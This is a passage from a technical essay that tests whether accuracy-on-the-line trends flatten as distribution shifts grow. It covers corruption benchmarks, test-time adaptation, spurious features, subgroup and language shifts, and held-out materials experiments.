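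Agreement could supply the missing data for Premise 4, since a researcher could use it to estimate slopes for hundreds of unlabelled test sets and compare them with any of the distances above. But the method works over the widest range of similarities when the true slope is at least 0.6, and that range narrows for larger shifts. The estimates are therefore least dependable for nearly flat lines, so testing Premise 3 would still require labels.

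## What happens as image corruptions get stronger

Artificial corruptions allow a nearly controlled experiment on shift size. A researcher can add more and more blur or noise to one set of labelled photographs and test the same models at each step. The objects and labels stay the same, so any change in the trend line comes from the corruption. But the most detailed results compare different kinds of corruption rather than different strengths of the same kind.

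### What a severity level fixes

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created the standard test sets for image corruptions. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects such as pixelation. Each corruption has five severity levels, giving 75 test sets. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because they want to measure how well networks perform on corruptions they weren't trained on.

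A severity level fixes the settings of the program that produces the corruption. Some randomness remains, so every foggy image has its own cloud pattern. The levels rank the strengths of one corruption but have no common scale across corruptions, so level 3 blur is not necessarily as strong as level 3 noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does.

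*SwordBench* (2026) shows that the same severity level can affect accuracy differently even for similar corruptions. Gaussian noise visibly reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, from level 3, while shot noise did so only from level 4. The benchmark omits level 5 because the corruption often obscures the object. Even a perfect classifier can't recover the label then. The line may then flatten because the images have lost information, whether or not the models saw similar images in training.

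*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tried to put different corruptions on one scale before testing any model. It used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE) for pixel values between 0 and 1, where MSE is the average squared change in a pixel. The target was about 25 at level 1, a typical pixel change of about 6% of the full range, and 12 to 14 at level 5, a change of about 20–25%. A second measure compared the structure of the images. Even after this calibration, the new corruptions were often harsher than the older ones at level 5. The paper concludes that levels are comparable within one type of corruption, but that the same level does not imply equal difficulty across types.

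The usual benchmark score also hides any effect of severity, because it adds up a model's errors over all five levels. Suppose a better model leads a weaker one by 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 points at levels 1 to 5. Its average lead is 4 points, the same as if it had led by 4 at every level, so the average doesn't show that the line between the two models is flat at level 5.

ResNet-50's advantage over AlexNet, an older and weaker network, appears to shrink as the corruption gets harder. To adjust for difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's total error by AlexNet's. ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images, 57% under changed brightness, 66% under fog, 80% under Gaussian noise and 89% under glass blur, which imitates frosted glass.

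But the same pattern appears when the line drops without flattening. On clean images, AlexNet scores 56.5% and ResNet-50 scores 76.1%. With a probit slope of 1 and an intercept of −1, their accuracies would fall to 20% and 39%, and ResNet-50 would make 77% as many errors as AlexNet. With an intercept of −1.7, they would fall to 6% and 16%, and the error ratio would be 89%. So these error ratios can't show whether the slope has changed.

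### Close fits for fog, poor ones for noise

On CIFAR-10-C, how well the line fits depends heavily on the corruption. Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.990 for fog across 790 models, and 0.940 for brightness across 519. Snow, frost, defocus blur and three other corruptions also gave close fits. Gaussian noise gave one of the worst fits of the 19 corruptions they tested.

The line for fog is both tight and steep; *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports a slope of 0.83. The CIFAR-10 training set contains no computer-generated fog, so under a strict definition of support these images require extrapolation. Accuracy gains still carry over to them, contrary to Premise 3. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that fog mainly lowers contrast, and that ordinary photographs already vary in contrast. That reply requires defining support by coverage in some feature space.

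Miller and colleagues also compared two kinds of Gaussian noise of similar magnitude, using the same models and CIFAR-10 test images. One was isotropic and changed each pixel value independently and by the same typical amount, like static. The other had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so it varied more smoothly across the image, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. The R² was 0.44 for isotropic noise and 0.93 for covariance-matched noise, in line with their theorem for Gaussian data.

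The kind of shift can therefore matter even when its size is roughly fixed. These two shifts change pixels by about the same amount on average, but in-distribution accuracy predicts shifted accuracy far better for one than for the other.

The comparison is less informative about flattening, because R² depends on both the slope and the scatter. Both plots contain the same models, so the spread of in-distribution accuracies is the same. Given the two R² values, the ratio of slope to typical residual must then be about four times as large for the matched noise. The slope could be four times as steep, the residuals a quarter as large, or both could differ by smaller factors.

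The Gaussian model predicts a slope of 1/√(1 + k) when the added matched noise has k times the variance of the noise already in the data. The slope is 0.71 for k = 1, 0.45 for k = 4 and 0.30 for k = 10. The line flattens gradually as the noise gets stronger, with no sudden change at the edge of the training data.

Many corruptions gave straighter trends on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues do not explain why. An early draft of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), had already warned that results on 32 × 32 images, the size used in CIFAR-10, do not predict robustness on larger images.

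### How the slope varies between corruptions

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 and pruned them by removing between 50% and 95% of their weights. They fitted a probit line through the pruned versions of each design and reported the average slope and average R² across the three designs.

They also sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency. Low-frequency corruptions vary slowly across an image, while high-frequency ones differ sharply from one pixel to the next. The table gives the average slopes, with R² in brackets, for networks trained on clean images and on images with added Gaussian noise.

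| Test set | Frequency of the change | Slope, clean training | Slope, training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Low | 0.91 (0.92) | 0.89 (0.86) |
| Brightness | Low | 0.99 (0.98) | 1.01 (0.97) |
| Contrast | Low | 1.01 (0.87) | 0.55 (0.54) |
| Defocus blur | Middle | 0.47 (0.34) | 0.70 (0.60) |
| Pixelation | Middle | 0.11 (0.13) | 0.68 (0.55) |
| Gaussian noise | High | −1.11 (0.23) | 0.88 (0.94) |
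| Impulse noise | High | −0.64 (0.32) | 0.75 (0.67) |

The slopes for models trained on clean images partly match the hypothesis. They are near 1 for changes in brightness and contrast, which also occur in ordinary photographs, and much lower for blur and pixelation. For Gaussian noise, the slope becomes steep when the training images contain similar noise.

Other entries fit less well. The slopes for the two kinds of noise are negative instead of close to zero, and their low R² values mean the points are widely scattered. Training with noise also cut the slope for contrast from 1.01 to 0.55, and it is not obvious why adding noise to the training images would make contrast changes require more extrapolation.

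The slope also depends on how the researchers pruned the networks. For Gaussian noise, the slope was 0.55 with conventional pruning, which removes weights during or after training, though the R² was only 0.16. The slope was −1.16 for networks made by selecting weights from a randomly initialized network without training them. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that the second method makes networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions and can produce a negative trend. The negative slope in the table may therefore reflect the mix of pruning methods as well as the noise.

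On ImageNet, the order is reversed. Across 28 standard networks and five designed to resist corruption, the slope was 0.93 for ImageNet-V2, 1.28 for contrast, 1.39 for defocus blur and 1.73 for Gaussian noise. The five robust networks may have affected these slopes, and the R² for Gaussian noise was only 0.65. Still, Gaussian noise had the steepest positive slope here and the most negative slope in the other set of experiments. If distance from the training data determines the slope, its effect must depend on the dataset and model family.

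These results compare kinds of corruption, so they do not show what happens as one corruption gets stronger. Dünkel and colleagues fitted lines at graded strengths, but those lines may be in percentages, so they do not settle the question either.

A simple calculation shows what a stronger corruption would have to do to flatten the line. Suppose it makes every model lose a share L of its correct answers and correct a share G of its wrong ones. Then

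shifted accuracy = G + (1 − L − G) · in-distribution accuracy,

and the slope in percentages is 1 − L − G. If L rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and G from 0.05 to 0.1, the slope falls from 0.75 to 0.3.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports changes of this kind in models that answer questions about images. More severe corruption did more harm to originally correct answers. It also improved originally wrong answers more, though this improvement was smaller than the harm. The paper attributes the improvement to unstable predictions, not to real correction. However, it measures how strongly the models support each answer option, which can change without altering the final answer. The formula also assumes that all models lose the same share of their correct answers. If better models lose a smaller share, the line flattens less.

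### Ten steps of noise on handwritten digits

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied a single corruption in much finer steps. Their NoisyMNIST dataset adds Gaussian noise to images of handwritten digits in ten steps. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise's standard deviation rises by 0.08 per step, to 0.8 at step 10. They trained models on clean images and on images from step 1, the mildest noise, and tested them at every step.

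They compared standard training with more than 20 methods designed to help models generalize to new conditions, including Mixup, CAD and VREx. They tested each method on a small four-layer network and a ResNet-50. For each combination, they trained 20 models and selected the three most accurate at step 4. The table shows the average accuracy of those three models for a few combinations.

| Training method and network | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
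|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Standard, ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Mixup, small network | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| CAD, small network | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| VREx, small network | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| VREx, ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

With two further steps of noise, the small network's accuracy under standard training fell from 77.8% to 26.5%. CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at step 4 but more than ten points behind at step 6. To see why some models failed sooner, Li and colleagues mapped which parts of the images influenced their answers. They compared two models that were both highly accurate on clean images. The one with standard training relied on small local details, which noise easily destroys, while the CAD model relied more on the overall shape of the digit.

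This experiment shows that rankings are unstable, but it does not measure the slope of a trend line, because the table compares one noisy test set with another rather than with in-distribution accuracy. Some of the decline is also expected because Li and colleagues chose the models that did best at step 4. If models are all highly accurate on clean images but differ widely under noise, their results show scatter rather than a flatter line.

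The two rows for standard training show why the scale matters. ResNet-50's lead over the small network grows from 20 points at step 4 to 36 at step 5, then falls to 28 at step 6. On the probit scale, the lead shrinks at each step, from 1.18 to 1.05 to 0.75. A flattening line would produce a shrinking probit lead, but the comparison covers only two groups, and the ResNet-50 result at step 6 has a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

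Any explanation of the collapse would have to rely on coverage, not strict support. All ten steps lie inside the support of the training distribution, as in the Gaussian model, because Gaussian noise can take any value. But no training set of realistic size would contain an image covered in static four times as strong as at step 1.

A second dataset, RotatedMNIST, contains digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, up to 80. Li and colleagues trained models on clean digits plus one shifted set to test whether robustness to a strong shift extends to milder ones. Models trained on clean and very noisy digits were generally also better at the noise levels in between. But training on upright and strongly rotated digits did not guarantee good accuracy at smaller angles, and could even reduce accuracy at the mildest rotations compared with training on upright digits alone.

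Like the chair at 20°, these smaller angles lie inside the range of training angles, but many are far from any training example. The result agrees with Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that nearby training examples matter more than being inside the range.

### Adapting networks to corrupted images

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, varied the models but kept the corrupted images the same, with every corruption at severity level 5. Under Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10 networks with about 92% to 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 10% to 50% on the corrupted images, and the R² was below 0.4.

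They then applied test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using unlabelled test images. The simplest method replaces only the batch-normalization statistics, as Schneider and colleagues had done. Another method, TENT, also adjusts some parameters of the batch-normalization layers to make the network's predictions more confident. After adaptation with either method, the R² for Gaussian noise was close to 1.

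The features just before the output help explain the change. Kim and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the class means of clean and noisy images, which is 1 when the means point in the same direction. With adaptation, it rose from about 0.69 to 0.99, and the similarity between the covariances rose from 0.75 to 0.97. After adaptation, the noise therefore mainly rescaled the features, the condition under which the Gaussian model predicts an exact line with slope α/γ.

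They estimated α and γ from how much the class means and covariances changed, then compared the predicted slope with the slope fitted to the accuracies.

| What differed between the adapted models | Predicted slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| Network design, new batch statistics only | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Network design, TENT | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Batch size | 0.83 | 0.81 |
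| Length of original training | 0.78 | 0.84 |

At the highest severity level, the slope is still at least 0.76. The images contain as much noise as before, so neither the strength of the corruption nor the loss of information in the images can fully explain the original scatter. Much of the scatter came from the way noise changed the networks' features. This makes it unlikely that strong corruption by itself prevents accuracy gains from carrying over to corrupted images.

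A supporter of the hypothesis could object that the adapted networks may no longer be extrapolating, because they have seen the noisy images, though not their labels, and adaptation moves those images closer to the training data as measured in each network's own features. But replacing the batch statistics leaves all the learned weights unchanged. If such a small change turns extrapolation into interpolation, the distinction depends on the network at least as much as on the data.

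Adaptation made the trend more linear without closing the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. Under shot noise on ImageNet-C, the points lay close to a line, but a gap of about 40 percentage points remained. On Camelyon17, TENT raised the R² for accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97.

How well the line fits also depends on which part of the network adapts. Under Gaussian noise, a method that changed only the final classifier reached an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.99 for a method that updated the batch statistics. Kim and colleagues suggest that changing only the classifier may leave the features misaligned, but they do not have a complete theoretical explanation. Their tests used a single severity level, so they can't show whether the slope for adapted networks falls as the noise increases.

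## Comparing trend lines across benchmarks

A corruption program changes only one property of an image, whereas benchmarks built from separately collected datasets differ in many ways at once, as shifts in practice usually do. Across these benchmarks, researchers have found steep lines, flat lines, downward-sloping lines, curves, and scattered points with no clear trend. The size of the shift explains some of this variety, but much of it depends on whether features that helped in training become misleading.

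### 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine network designs pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a new task. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks in total, varying the data augmentation, learning rate, training length, number of training images, and whether they updated the whole network or only its last layer.

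The data were 36 image datasets grouped into ten tasks. Datasets within a task share the same classes but differ in style, place or equipment. For most tasks, Wenzel and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on each of the others, which gave 172 pairs of training and shifted data. They describe four typical scatter plots:

- a rising line;
- a vertical line, where models have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy but very different shifted accuracies;
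- a horizontal line, where every model does very badly under the shift, whatever its in-distribution accuracy;
- a cloud with no clear trend.

The next table gives the usual pattern in each task, with the average accuracies of DeiT, the design with the lowest average error.

| Task | Pairs | Usual pattern | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome (household objects in four styles) | 12 | Rising | 87% | 66% |
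| DomainNet (photographs, paintings, doodles and other styles) | 30 | Rising | 68% | 30% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 12 | Rising or vertical | 97% | 67% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 12 | Rising or vertical | 88% | 67% |
| SVIRO (rendered interiors of ten car models) | 90 | Vertical | 99% | 78% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife at four camera locations) | 12 | Horizontal or cloud | 87% | 34% |
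| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 1 | Vertical | 98% | 84% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 1 | Rising | 53% | 46% |
| iWildCam (wildlife at many camera locations) | 1 | Rising | 73% | 71% |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 1 | Rising | 8% | 6% |

Only the horizontal line matches Premise 3, and Terra Incognita is the only task where it is typical. More than half of the pairs come from SVIRO, so counting pairs would misrepresent how common each pattern is. Wenzel and colleagues never saw a falling line, and when they gave each task equal weight, the average rank correlation between in-distribution and shifted error was 0.49.

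Wenzel and colleagues doubted that easy training data explains the vertical lines, although nearly every SVIRO model scores close to 100% in distribution. If the training data were simply too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, the same networks should do best under every shift, but the order looked largely random from one pair to the next. Whatever the cause, a vertical line shows scatter rather than flattening, and its slope is almost undetermined because the models hardly differ in in-distribution accuracy.

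### Patterns and shift size

The size of the accuracy drop poorly predicts the shape of the trend line. DeiT loses about 21 percentage points on both OfficeHome and SVIRO, but the lines rise on OfficeHome and are vertical on SVIRO. DeiT loses more than half of its accuracy on both DomainNet and Terra Incognita, yet all DomainNet pairs show clear rising trends and no Terra Incognita pair does.

Wenzel and colleagues checked this more generally by comparing each task's difficulty with the correlation between in-distribution and shifted error. They measured difficulty as the share of in-distribution accuracy that models lose under the shift, averaged over models and pairs. The correlation appeared to be roughly independent of difficulty. If hard shifts generally produced flat lines, one would expect weaker correlations on the harder tasks, although correlation does not measure slope.

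A line can be both low and steep, as on RxRx1. The weakest design averaged 1.7% accuracy in distribution and 1.5% under the shift, while the strongest averaged 12.5% and 9.5%. A probit line through these two points has a slope of about 0.9.

Diversity shift, a measure of non-overlap, fits the patterns better than the accuracy drop does. Ye and colleagues estimated low diversity shift for ImageNet-V2 and OfficeHome, which have rising lines. Their estimates were much higher for PACS, which has a mixture of rising and vertical lines, and highest for Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, neither of which has a clean rising line in the comparison by Wenzel and colleagues.

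This gives some support to Premise 4, but it covers only five benchmarks, and the estimate for Camelyon17 is very imprecise. The plots also go from clean lines to several kinds of disorder along the order. Only one benchmark typically has flat lines, and even some of its plots are clouds of points. *NICO++* (2023), another image benchmark, measures covariate shift on PACS, VLCS, DomainNet, OfficeHome and others, so a researcher could repeat the comparison with a different measure of shift and fitted slopes.

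DomainNet is the hardest case for the hypothesis. Wenzel and colleagues presume that it has a strong covariate shift, and some of its pairs go from photographs to quick doodles. A defender could answer that the networks saw many kinds of photographs during pretraining, so one fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs may not be extrapolating. That answer is weaker for networks fine-tuned on photographs and tested on doodles, because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs and covers doodles much less well.

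The contrast between DomainNet and Terra Incognita also weakens in the averages. A probit line fitted through the average accuracies of the nine network designs has a slope of about 0.8 for each task. Nine averages are a small sample, and a trend across all twelve Terra Incognita pairs need not appear in any single pair. Still, the designs that did better in distribution also tended to do better at new camera locations.

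Terra Incognita shows a clear rising trend in a different set-up. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained models on three camera locations together and tested them on the fourth. Across nearly 3,000 models, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89. The additional training locations may have covered the fourth better, as the hypothesis would suggest. But the models were also far more varied, including older designs and networks trained from scratch, so the wider range of accuracies could also explain the difference.

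### Features that become misleading

Teney and colleagues order the patterns by the size of the shift. Mild shifts, such as the one from ImageNet to its replication, produce rising lines. Larger shifts break the correlation and can produce vertical lines, clouds of points or falling lines. Under the most extreme shifts, no model does well on the shifted data and the line is horizontal.

This resembles the flattening hypothesis, but the ordering is based on judgement, not a measured distance. Teney and colleagues call it "rather informal" and suggest developing it with the measures of Ye and colleagues. It is also unclear where the falling line belongs in the ordering. Teney and colleagues treat it as an intermediate pattern in one place, but also cite falling trends on language tasks with severe shifts and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

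The flattening hypothesis, in Premise 3, is that better models gain nothing on the shifted data because they could not learn about the new inputs from the training data. Teney and colleagues instead point to spurious features, which predict the label in training but not after the shift. A larger shift makes more of these features misleading, so models that rely on them gain accuracy in distribution and lose it after the shift. On this account, the line can be flat at an intermediate shift, where the benefit of better features cancels the harm from misleading ones, and would fall if the shift grew further.

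They prove that in linear regression, a change to the model can lower in-distribution error while raising shifted error. The target y depends on some invariant features in the same way before and after the shift. Each spurious feature equals y plus noise, and the shift changes the strength of that noise. Adding another spurious feature to a model always lowers its in-distribution error, but raises its shifted error if the noise changes by more than a threshold that depends on the other features.

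A small case makes the theorem concrete. Let y = x + ε, where x is the invariant feature and x and ε both have variance 1. Let the spurious feature be s = y + αz, where z is also noise of variance 1 and α is 0.5 in training. A model that uses only x predicts y = x and has an error of 1 in both settings. A model that uses both features makes the prediction

x + 0.8 · (s − x),

because 0.8 = 1/(1 + α²) is the best weight for the training data. Its in-distribution error is 0.2. If α changes to α′, its shifted error is 0.04 + 0.64α′², while the error of the first model stays at 1.

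| α′ after the shift | Shifted error, x only | Shifted error, x and s | Slope of the error line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 (no shift) | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| 1.22 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.60 | −2 |

As the spurious feature gets noisier, the slope falls from 1 to 0 and then becomes negative. If the noise is Gaussian, every row except the first has the same support as the training data, so nothing here requires extrapolation in the strict sense. The line is flat at only one value of α′, so flatness isn't the limit for large shifts.

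The example does not directly refute the hypothesis, because its shift is not a covariate shift. The best prediction of y for given values of x and s changes with α. But image backgrounds can have the same effect under pure covariate shift if the object in the picture always determines its label.

### The same hospital, several trends

Camelyon17 is the main real dataset on which Teney and colleagues tested this account. The accuracy of Miller and colleagues' models varied widely on its unseen hospital, and the plot by Wenzel and colleagues shows a vertical line. The falling trend that Teney and colleagues found within single networks was hard to see because the models covered a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy.

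They therefore trained models to differ from one another. On top of each of ten frozen networks, they trained 24 linear classifiers at a time, minimizing

classification loss + λ · diversity loss,

with λ = 10. The diversity loss adds up the inner products of the classifiers' gradients, which show how each classifier's answer responds to small changes in the features. Two classifiers that rely on the same features have similar gradients and incur a high loss, so training pushes them towards different features. Repeating this with ten random seeds and ten training lengths gave about 24,000 classifiers.

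These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies, and the falling trend became obvious. In some networks, shifted accuracy, measured at the other hospital, first rose with in-distribution accuracy, then peaked and fell as in-distribution accuracy increased further.

One objection is that researchers don't normally train classifiers this way. The experiment shows what is possible with a fixed set of features, while the flattening hypothesis is about what happens when researchers improve models by ordinary means. Teney and colleagues partly answer this objection with their conventionally trained classifiers, which show a weaker version of the same decline. They also concede that it is hard to estimate how common falling trends are.

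They looked for falling trends in five other datasets, using only standard training methods and recording accuracy after every round of training. Four of them had such trends to some degree:

- For research abstracts from later years, the models with the best in-distribution accuracy were clearly not the ones with the best shifted accuracy.
- Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, showed the same conflict.
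- On CivilComments, a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not, it was pronounced when they fine-tuned a whole language model and minimal when they trained only a linear classifier.
- For yearbook portraits from other periods, the trend mostly rose, with a small reversal among the most accurate models.

Hospital readmission records, the fifth dataset, had a mostly rising trend.

Other sets of models on Camelyon17 gave still different trends. The trend was shallow and very loose for the neural networks in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, but close to a straight line for the networks that Kim and colleagues adapted to the new hospital's images. A distance between the two sets of tissue images, computed once in a fixed feature space, could not predict all of these patterns, because the images are the same and the models differ.

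### Curved trends inside the support

Shifts between subgroups test Premise 2 more directly. If every subgroup occurs in training and only the proportions change, the shifted inputs stay inside the support of the training distribution. The Waterbirds training set, for example, includes all four combinations of bird type and background, though two are rare.

A calculation shows how the trend can fall and then rise. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of training images but only 50% of shifted images.

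| What the model relies on | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The bird, recognized 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| The background alone | 95% | 50% |
| The bird, recognized 97% of the time | 97% | 97% |

The second model is 15 points more accurate than the first in distribution but 30 points less accurate under the shift. The last model is better on both. The trend is V-shaped even though the shift is a pure covariate shift inside the support.

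In *On the Nonlinear Correlation of ML Performance Across Data Subpopulations*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2022) plotted real results, with accuracy on the majority subgroup against accuracy on the minority subgroup. The points formed a crescent, which they call a "moon shape", and a straight line fits it badly. Teney and colleagues describe a transition point in these results, where the correlation is negative among models on one side and positive among those on the other. In controlled experiments, Liang and colleagues found that strengthening the spurious correlation in the training data made the curve more pronounced.

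*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that predict shifted accuracy without labels. These methods fail on subgroup shifts where an attribute is strongly but spuriously linked to the label. But five methods worked reasonably well on subgroups made from the seven object categories in PACS, which have no strong spurious correlation. Their average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the category. This suggests that the spurious correlation causes the failures, not the change in proportions. The results concern predicting accuracy, not the slope, but they separate two kinds of subgroup shift that Premise 2 treats alike.

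Noise in the training labels can also turn a rising line into a falling one. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies data with wrong labels and many nuisance features, which carry no information about the correct label. A model can fit the wrong labels only by using the nuisance features. This does little harm on ordinary test data, where those features behave as they did in training, but a shift in them can cause many errors.

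Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shifted error of linear classifiers under such conditions and show falling trends in synthetic and real data. More training data did not remove the problem and sometimes made it worse. The shift here may well move inputs outside the range of the training data, as Premise 3 requires, but the line falls instead of staying flat.

### Language benchmarks

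In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced BOSS, a text benchmark covering five tasks and 20 datasets. They varied in-distribution performance by changing model size, training length, the number of training examples and the number of adjustable parameters. They found three types of relation between in-distribution and shifted performance: a rising straight line, a rising line with a bend, and a V shape in which shifted performance first falls and then rises.

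Any hypothesis about a single slope fits poorly when the trend bends or forms a V. With the same two datasets, a researcher would report a falling line after testing only models from the left side of the V, but a steep one after testing only later models.

How Yuan and colleagues chose their datasets also limits what we can learn from BOSS about shift size. They looked for shifted datasets that came from different sources, had low semantic similarity to the training data, and caused a large drop in performance. The first two criteria depend only on the texts, so they could help test Premise 4, but the third depends on the models' results. The benchmark therefore has few mild shifts and few large shifts that do little harm, and testing the hypothesis requires both for comparison.

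In *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), another collection of shifted tests for language models, in-distribution and shifted accuracy are weakly correlated on tasks where shifted accuracy is low. That fits the idea that severe shifts flatten the line, but models performing close to chance would also produce weak correlations.

Teney and colleagues point to a clearer contrast in earlier results from *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). On three benchmarks for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. On question answering, the two accuracies tended to rise together. Teney and colleagues consider the inference shifts severe and the question-answering shifts milder, which fits their ordering. But the two tasks differ in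 more than the size of the shift, because the inference training data are also well known to contain shortcuts, such as words that tend to occur with one answer.

### Falling trends inside a rising line

A clean rising line can combine groups of inputs with very different trends. Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to find such groups. They train many models and record which shifted examples each model gets right. An optimizer then selects a fixed number of these examples to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible. To avoid fitting chance patterns, they choose the examples using one set of models and measure the correlation on another.

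The table shows the largest selections on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test set | Full size | Largest selection with a falling trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
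| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the selected 77%. Both can be true because accuracy on the full set is a weighted average of accuracy on the selected 77% and on the remaining 23%. When both in-distribution and shifted accuracy are percentages, the slopes average the same way. If the selected 77% had a slope of −0.2 and the full set had a slope of 0.5, the remaining 23% would need a slope of about 2.8.

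The method searches for the worst correlation, so it does not show that a naturally occurring group of patients or animals would have a falling trend. When Salaudeen and colleagues used different families of network architecture for selection and testing, the effect weakened but did not disappear for the chest X-rays. The X-ray selection had some medical pattern, since patients with certain conditions of the lung lining made up a larger share of it than of the full set. Random selections of the same size kept the strong positive correlation.

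The examples that models most often got wrong gave correlations near zero, so a test set of very hard examples can look uninformative without containing any misleading feature. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the shifted images farthest from the training data, measuring distance in CLIP's feature space. The correlations for these images were often positive and sometimes stronger than for random selections, which is evidence against the hypothesis that distance from the training data flattens the trend. On PACS, even the ten farthest images gave a correlation of 0.52.

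Of all the benchmark results, this one comes closest to testing Premise 4 with the task and models held fixed, and it goes against the premise. It isn't conclusive, because a positive correlation is compatible with a shallow slope, and CLIP's features may not reflect what the tested models use. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance alone stops accuracy gains from carrying over to shifted data.

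Whether a selection of examples has a falling trend also depends on the models' training data. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that they had not trained on these datasets and found correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 on the selected examples. They caution that this does not prove the models are robust, because the two test sets may differ equally from the models' training data, or that data may have included images from both.

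In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. They show that the clean line disappears when these conditions hold, so a benchmark with a clean line doesn't meet them. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, describes one such condition. The spurious correlation must reverse under the shift, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

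Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on any test set where treated patients are common, including one from another hospital, but will miss untreated patients. The line relating accuracy at two hospitals with many treated patients could be steep even if their X-rays looked quite different.

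Most of the popular benchmarks that the 2025 paper audits have clean lines, and the paper concludes that these benchmarks do not test robustness to spurious correlations. It recommends prioritizing benchmarks without such lines. This is reasonable for testing robustness, but following the recommendation would bias a test of the flattening hypothesis, because it selects benchmarks by the slope or fit that the hypothesis is supposed to predict.

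## Experiments that hold out elements, molecules and visual factors

Researchers who build a benchmark from existing datasets have little control over which inputs are new to a model. They can test the effect of a shift more directly by removing a known group from the training data, such as every material that contains oxygen, and testing models on that group. One such experiment on crystalline materials provides some of the best evidence that larger shifts flatten the line, although some of its lines slope downward instead. Experiments on images and drug molecules have had more mixed results.

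### Materials with a missing element

In the materials study by Li and colleagues, models predict formation energy, the energy change per atom when a material forms from its pure elements. The data come from three databases of calculated properties: JARVIS with 76,000 materials, the Materials Project with 146,000, and OQMD with about a million. For each task, the researchers held out all materials that contain a certain element, contain any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or have a certain crystal symmetry. They trained models on the rest and tested them on the held-out materials. This gave more than 700 tasks with at least 200 test materials each.

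They compared five types of model: two ensembles of decision trees (random forest and XGBoost), a neural network given features of the electron density (GMP), a graph neural network that represents atoms and their bonds (ALIGNN), and a language model given a description of the crystal (LLM-Prop). Their R² measures how well a single model predicts, not how well a trend line fits. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse.

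Most tasks were easy. On the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the missing-element tasks, and XGBoost in 68%. The worst failures were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. When space groups, the finest classification of crystal symmetry, were held out one at a time, ALIGNN stayed above 0.95 in every case.

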